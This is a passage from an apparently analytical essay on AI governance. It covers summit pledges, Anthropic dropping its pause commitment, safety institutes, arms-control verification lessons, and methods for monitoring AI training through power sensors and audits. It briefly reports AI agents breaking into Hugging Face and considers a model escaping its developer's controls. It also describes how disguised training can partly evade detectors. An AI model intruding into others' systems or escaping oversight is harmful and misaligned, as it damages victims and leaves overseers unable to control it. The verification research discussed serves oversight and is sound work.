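Critics have also cited the Seoul text against a company that signed it. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety information until weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The exchange resembles Schimmelfennig's rhetorical entrapment, except that the loose wording of the commitments allowed Google to dispute the facts instead of giving way.

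### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than the Seoul text. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that drops this promise. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports.

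The company's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers continued and set the pace of development. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic was claiming to be in an assurance game and to have lost confidence that the others would restrain themselves. Nothing governments or companies had signed by February 2026 gave it much reason to expect that restraint.

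The same reasoning is very convenient for a company that earns money by staying ahead, and every competitor could use it equally well. Outsiders can't easily tell a developer that would stop if others did from one that would not. Amodei's signature on "Pacing the Frontier" five months later is consistent with either kind of developer, because the letter asks for tools that would let everyone slow down together, and asking for them commits the company to nothing until they exist.

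The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot control, because that promise made no exception for firms without a lead. Anthropic announced and explained its new policy openly. No government appears to have objected on the ground that the company had signed the Seoul text. If other signatories do not complain when one of them qualifies a promise, the next company risks little by doing the same.

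The Paris Declaration did not restore what was lost either. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in November to have mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training. Such mechanisms are useful in an emergency, but having them is different from agreeing on when to use them.

### Would the safety institutes have come anyway?

Supporters of the summits usually point to the safety institutes, public bodies that test frontier models. According to UK Parliament, the British government launched the first around the time of the Bletchley summit, encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand, and arranged for a report on the science of AI risk under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. At the Paris meeting of November 2026, Britain and Japan offered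 their institutes' expertise.

The declaration itself can't have produced the earliest of these results. Britain had set up a taskforce on frontier AI by the summer of 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October, a week before the signing at Bletchley, that it would become an institute. The American government announced its own institute on the first day of the summit. Anthropic had published its safety policy in September.

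The summit itself, as distinct from the declaration's text, probably did affect the timing. A government hosting a summit on AI safety wants something to announce, and companies that wanted to attend had a reason to publish their policies by then. Britain already had the money and staff for an institute, so it might have created one without the summit, but perhaps not that autumn.

The declarations are more likely to have influenced the institutes that opened later. South Korea and Canada both opened theirs in November 2024, after joining the Seoul agreement to build a network of institutes. But both governments had already worked on AI policy for years, and South Korea had a further motive as host of the Seoul summit. The network is the only result that came fairly directly from a declaration, because the institutes could hardly have formed a joint body without some agreement to do so.

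The AI safety institutes have continued their work, but the word "safety" has been dropped from some of their names. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members kept testing models when the political language changed, which suggests that a funded organisation is more durable than the principle its founders announced.

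Governments did less well on a promise that would have limited companies more. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks and develop proposals before the Paris summit. The 2025 Paris statement contained no such thresholds. In September 2026 the Call still referred to capability thresholds without defining them.

### Crisis or preparation

The events of 2026 offer some support for the view that crises, rather than statements of principle, create international regimes. In February, governments meeting in New Delhi took note of voluntary projects. By November, after AI agents had attacked a real company, nine of those governments were promising to publish test results and protect whistleblowers, although the principles were much the same as in February.

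The opposing view is that a crisis gives governments a reason to act, but earlier texts supply the plan. Both played a part after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. By that September, states had adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They could work so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines in January 1985 on which events to report and what information to give. States had shown little interest in making the guidelines binding before the accident, but without them the negotiators would have had to settle the technical details from the beginning.

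Preparation helped California make AI rules without a disaster to prompt them. In September 2025, ten months before the attack on Hugging Face, the state required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its legislators noted in the law that major companies already published such frameworks voluntarily, a practice the Seoul commitments had helped spread. But California is a single state with courts and a regulator, which makes turning a voluntary practice into law far easier there than among rival governments.

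Between states, the AI texts seem to have done less to prepare later agreements than the nuclear guidelines did. The Paris signatories named the Seoul commitments and the Call as groundwork, and the wording on evaluation does build on both. The record on incident reporting is less encouraging. In May 2024 the governments behind the safety institutes agreed that their network would monitor AI incidents. When a serious one occurred in July 2026, the public learned of it from the companies involved, and two months later 20 countries were still calling for a system of shared reports. The Paris signatories did commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but they did not settle how to classify incidents or agree to create a new body for this work. They only saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

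## What can be verified before anyone can enforce

Governments can check a promise long before anyone can punish a breach of it. Verification is a chain of five steps:

1. Define the forbidden act.
2. Find an observable sign, meaning something an inspector can see that stands in for an act that is hard to see.
3. Obtain access to the place where the sign would appear.
4. Judge whether the evidence shows a breach.
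5. Report the finding to the other parties.

If one of the five steps fails, the later ones are useless. Few promises about AI get past the first step, but the pledges against anti-satellite missile tests pass all five, because other countries can track the debris from their own territory and publish what they find.

### Promises too vague to check

Xi Jinping said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control. Suppose an inspector visits a command post and finds one officer watching forty drones on a screen. She could report that the officer is in control or that no human could control forty drones at once, and either report would be consistent with Xi's statement. More access would not help her, because she has no definition of human control to check against.

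By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that uses a numerical limit to define what is forbidden. Nobody could train an AI model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The proposal comes from a research institute that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, and no government has adopted it.

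An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they have been training can estimate whether the site could have exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ operations. If a modern AI chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need about 29,000 days to reach the limit, and a thousand chips would need 29 days. Naval officers used similar indirect evidence when they inferred a slaving voyage from shackles and water casks.

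A precise limit on training can still be set at the wrong level. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computing can achieve. A limit that seemed strict in 2025 could be lax by 2028. The limit is also low enough to be hard to police, because a thousand chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

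Governments can use a declaration to settle what counts as an incident, what a report must contain and which office receives it, even before they agree on limits. A promise to "share information on serious incidents" leaves all three open. A more useful version might cover any case in which an AI system enters a computer outside its developer's control without permission. It might require a report to a named office within 72 hours, stating the model, the time and the systems affected. Everyone could then see whether a report was late or incomplete.

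The Paris Declaration's standard format for publishing test results is a small step toward verification. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says he has nothing against the declaration's content but that it will never work without regulators to follow up. He may be right that it won't change conduct on its own, but a common format would still make it easier for a later regulator to begin.

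### When an inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that most arms control fails at the third step, access. An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal where a state's forces are weak, which gives the state good reason to refuse even if it is complying.

Their model can be simplified as follows. A state that arms in secret succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and success soon becomes obvious. If it fails, the other side still detects the attempt with probability τ. Arming costs *k*, success would bring a gain *G*, and a state that is found out loses the benefits of the deal, *S*. If the state cares about the future almost as much as the present, it keeps the deal when

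[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Let *S* be 20, *G* 100 and *k* 2. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success, the other side must be able to detect at least a third of attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 87.5 per cent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

The detection rate also has an upper limit, because inspections can reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack. Suppose this happens above 60 per cent. Any rate between 33 and 60 per cent would then support a deal in the first case, but no rate would in the second. Coe and Vaynman find that without the upper limit, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible.

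Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both the concealment of weapons and his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

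Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor them. Checking aircraft and armies would have required inspectors. Britain feared they would discover its shortage of supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows that the cases were important, but not that the conflict between transparency and security caused all of that arming. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and governments that dislike a deal can always give secrecy as a respectable reason to refuse.

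Some inspection designs also reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors continuous access to only one missile plant on each side. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts developed a detector for the same treaty that told missile types apart by their neutron emissions. Both sides knew these checks could miss some cheating, but they did not need to catch all of it.

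A neutral inspectorate could also help if both sides trusted it to keep their secrets and report what it found. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without states or firms exposing their secrets. Most of those tools do not exist yet.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

A binding treaty can lack verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

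The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat.

Verification failed at several points. The Biological Weapons Convention defines the forbidden act partly by purpose, since it allows biological agents in quantities that have a peaceful justification, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Outsiders had no right of access, so they had to rely on poor evidence. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found it plausible that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, as the Soviet government claimed. He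 could not test this properly until 1992, when his team visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow band downwind of a military site. By then a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged it.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating as well, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Without inspections, American restraint did not reassure the people whose conduct it might have influenced.

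States negotiated a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American drug companies had lobbied against it because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). AI developers are likely to raise the same objection.

The convention forced the Soviet Union to hide its programme at considerable expense, and once Pasechnik had defected, Britain and the United States could accuse Moscow of breaking a promise. But the norm did not stop the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the convention's legal force did not make up for the lack of evidence.

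### How often a flag is right

Even good inspections produce false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sites are in breach, and that an inspection catches 80 per cent of breaches but wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliant sites. It flags 40 of the sites in breach and 95 of the 950 compliant ones, so only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30 per cent, are correct.

Most flags are wrong, even though the inspection seems accurate. Clean sites outnumber sites in breach by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among the clean sites produces more flags than the breaches do. If only 1 per cent of sites were in breach, fewer than 8 per cent of flags would be right.

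A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. Suppose it is equally accurate, and that a site counts as suspect only if both checks flag it:

| Rule | Guilty sites flagged, of 50 | Clean sites flagged, of 950 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both checks must flag the site | 32 | about 10 | 77% |
| Either check is enough | 48 | about 181 | 21% |

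If inspectors accuse a site only when both checks flag it, they miss 18 breaches instead of 10, but an accusation is now probably true. They could run the cheap check everywhere and the expensive one only at the 135 sites that the cheap one flags.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest state may be punished anyway. The earlier condition for keeping a promise, *q* × *c* > *g*, left out false alarms. If *f* is the chance of one, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*) × *c* > *g*. With a penalty of 30, one check deters cheating worth up to 21, and an honest site expects to lose 3. Requiring two flags lowers the deterrence limit slightly, to 18.9, but cuts the honest site's expected loss to 0.3. Coe and Vaynman similarly observe that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false positives become more likely.

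All of this depends on the checks being independent of each other. If both rely on records that the operator supplies, a single false record can hide a violation from both, and a single clerical error can cause both to flag a violation that never happened. A power reading and an interview with an employee are more likely to fail for different reasons.

### Autonomous weapons

Inspectors can count missiles, but they would learn little about autonomy by counting drones, because the need for human approval may be just a software setting. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" in 2025 and only "limited" after five more years of serious effort. Armies are also unlikely to let a rival examine the software in weapons they are using.

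Logs are the most direct evidence. A drone could record when its software identified a target, what its camera showed, and when an operator approved the strike. These records could reveal missing approvals, as well as approvals given too quickly for real review, such as when one officer approves 400 strikes in an hour, an average of nine seconds each.

An army could forge its logs, or refuse to release them because they reveal tactics. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. The army would keep its records secret but deposit a short digital fingerprint of each one with an international body. If someone later questioned an attack, the army would release the relevant record, and the body would check it against the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the deposit, but not that the record was true, so investigators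 would still want video, wreckage or witnesses. No international body collects such fingerprints now.

Testing records can show what a weapon is designed to do. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to finish an engagement within the time commanders intend, or else stop or ask for further human input. Observers at a test range could check this by letting the time run out, but the army could load different software the next day. Such tests are therefore good evidence of whether a state can build the safeguard, but not of whether it uses it in war.

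Limits on targets and areas seem easier to check, because investigators can see where a strike landed and whether it hit people or vehicles. But a strike on soldiers breaks the Red Cross's proposed rule only if no human chose them as targets, so investigators would also need to know whether a human did. States could avoid this problem by applying a limit to a type of drone however it is operated. For example, if states promised to keep all drones that can select their own targets out of towns, checking that promise would not require knowing who approved an attack.

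A rule on drones in towns would also require armies to give up some lawful uses with a human in charge. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when a ban on making any motor vehicles, civilian or military, would have been easier to monitor than a limit on tanks alone. No government would have accepted such a ban. The drone rule is far less extreme, but armies fighting in cities would probably still resist it.

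For now, countries will mostly verify their own autonomous weapons, through legal reviews, testing offices and parliaments. This can prevent accidents and careless use, but it does little to reassure a rival.

### Frontier AI: what exists and what is only proposed

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so it is easier to verify than a drone's software. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites and that rivals will protect their secrets, so they are not obviously optimistic about the technology. They are more optimistic about politics, since nobody has yet begun an effort on that scale.

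*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates three tasks in verifying such rules: checking that declared work is what the operator claims, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely independent ways to check, three relying on people and three on hardware.

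| Method | What it can show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | Large sites and their power supply | In use, but weak on what the chips are doing |
| Cloud billing records | Who rents how much computing | Companies hold them now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | False declarations, hidden projects | Possible with little preparation |
| Visits to data centres | Number and type of chips | Possible with consent, but no inspectorate has a right of entry |
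| Sensors on power cables | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Laboratory tests on a single chip |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Research designs |
| Security features inside chips | A trustworthy log of the chip's work | Some features are common, but their use for verification is unproven |

Most of the verification methods available now are old. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Billing records help identify large customers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer can split its work between several providers or countries. Whistleblowers can reveal almost any kind of breach if they are willing to take the risk, but that willingness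 is likely to vary between countries, which complicates an agreement between the United States and China.

Electricity use is a helpful but crude sign of a hidden site. Ten thousand chips drawing a kilowatt each use 10 megawatts, about as much as 8,000 American homes. A site of that size would be hard to hide from a rival's intelligence service, although it might pass for a factory. The thousand chips in the earlier example would use a tenth as much.

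Readings from individual chips are more informative. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it trained AI models, ran them or did unrelated work. Their software identified the type of work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that were new to it. When they disguised training as other work, one kind of disguise reduced the detection rate to between 48 and 88 per cent, but an additional test raised it to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

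Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a chip drew during permitted work, then monitored the current for departures from those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If every chip in a data centre produced alarms at the rate implied by the one false alarm, 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 an hour, and monitoring a random sample of 50 would still produce about 136 a day. The rate is very uncertain, because one alarm is too little evidence to estimate it precisely. Kimpson also found that if the operator had corrupted the original recordings, the monitor could miss real training without giving any sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control how the recordings are made.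 Neither study shows how well the method would work across thousands of chips.

Power sensors do not remove the conflict between transparency and security either. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out the design of the models running on them. But Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, so a deliberately coarse sensor might identify training while revealing less about the model, much as the missile sensor did in 1987.

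Recording the data traffic in and out of a cluster would provide separate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without either side having to trust the other's processors. The method covers only clusters that inspectors know about, so hidden clusters would require other methods.

### Outside evaluators and incident reports

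Evaluators can tell from chips and power use how much training took place, but they have to test the model itself to learn whether it is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that independent experts accept, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds no equivalent for AI. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet mature enough to settle disagreements between experts. Finding a dangerous ability is good evidence that the model has it, but an evaluator who finds none may have used the wrong test.

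Outside evaluators already work with several companies, but the companies set the terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary national agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company will have an outside auditor or evaluator check its safety controls, but that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. According to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*, companies may choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

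These choices weaken the last two steps of the chain. A company can pick a lenient auditor, and outsiders may never learn what the auditor found. The accord is stronger on timing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor by the deadline, but it will be much harder to tell whether the audit is any good.

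Incident reports depend on the honesty of the company or government that had the incident, so they work best when somebody else also has evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim had its own reasons to investigate. But if a model escapes its developer's controls and stays on the developer's own computers, only employees may know. Protecting whistleblowers is therefore part of verification, and governments could do it without waiting for new hardware.

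Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. A chip feature that lets inspectors see what a computer is doing might also let a government spy on ordinary users, which is a good reason to confine inspections to very large sites.

### Declare first, or refuse promises that nobody can check?

Advocates of declaring first argue that verification takes years to build and that nobody will build it without a purpose. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the authority to close its gaps quickly once political will appears. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously design its enforcement. A declaration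 might signal that openness, although a government can sign one without being open to a deal.

Critics argue that an unchecked promise restrains only honest states. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, adds that Washington often keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The United States did stay in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles for five years after accusing Russia of breaking it. But the main problem in those years was how to respond to the breach, which better verification would not have solved.

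The better order depends on what a state would lose if it kept its promise and its rival did not. If the promise is to report incidents or staff a hotline, the loss is small, and governments have little reason to wait. The first late or incomplete reports will also show them how the format should change. If the promise is to give up a weapon or stop training more capable models, the loss could be very large. In the assurance game described earlier, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. A signature is unlikely to provide that confidence, since a signed treaty did not stop the Soviet biologists from assuming that America was cheating.

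For these larger promises, governments could agree on the definition now, with the restraint taking effect only once a system of checks works. Meanwhile, they could let each other's inspectors try out methods at a few civilian data centres. But a government that dislikes the limit can object to every proposed method. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests partly because the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.
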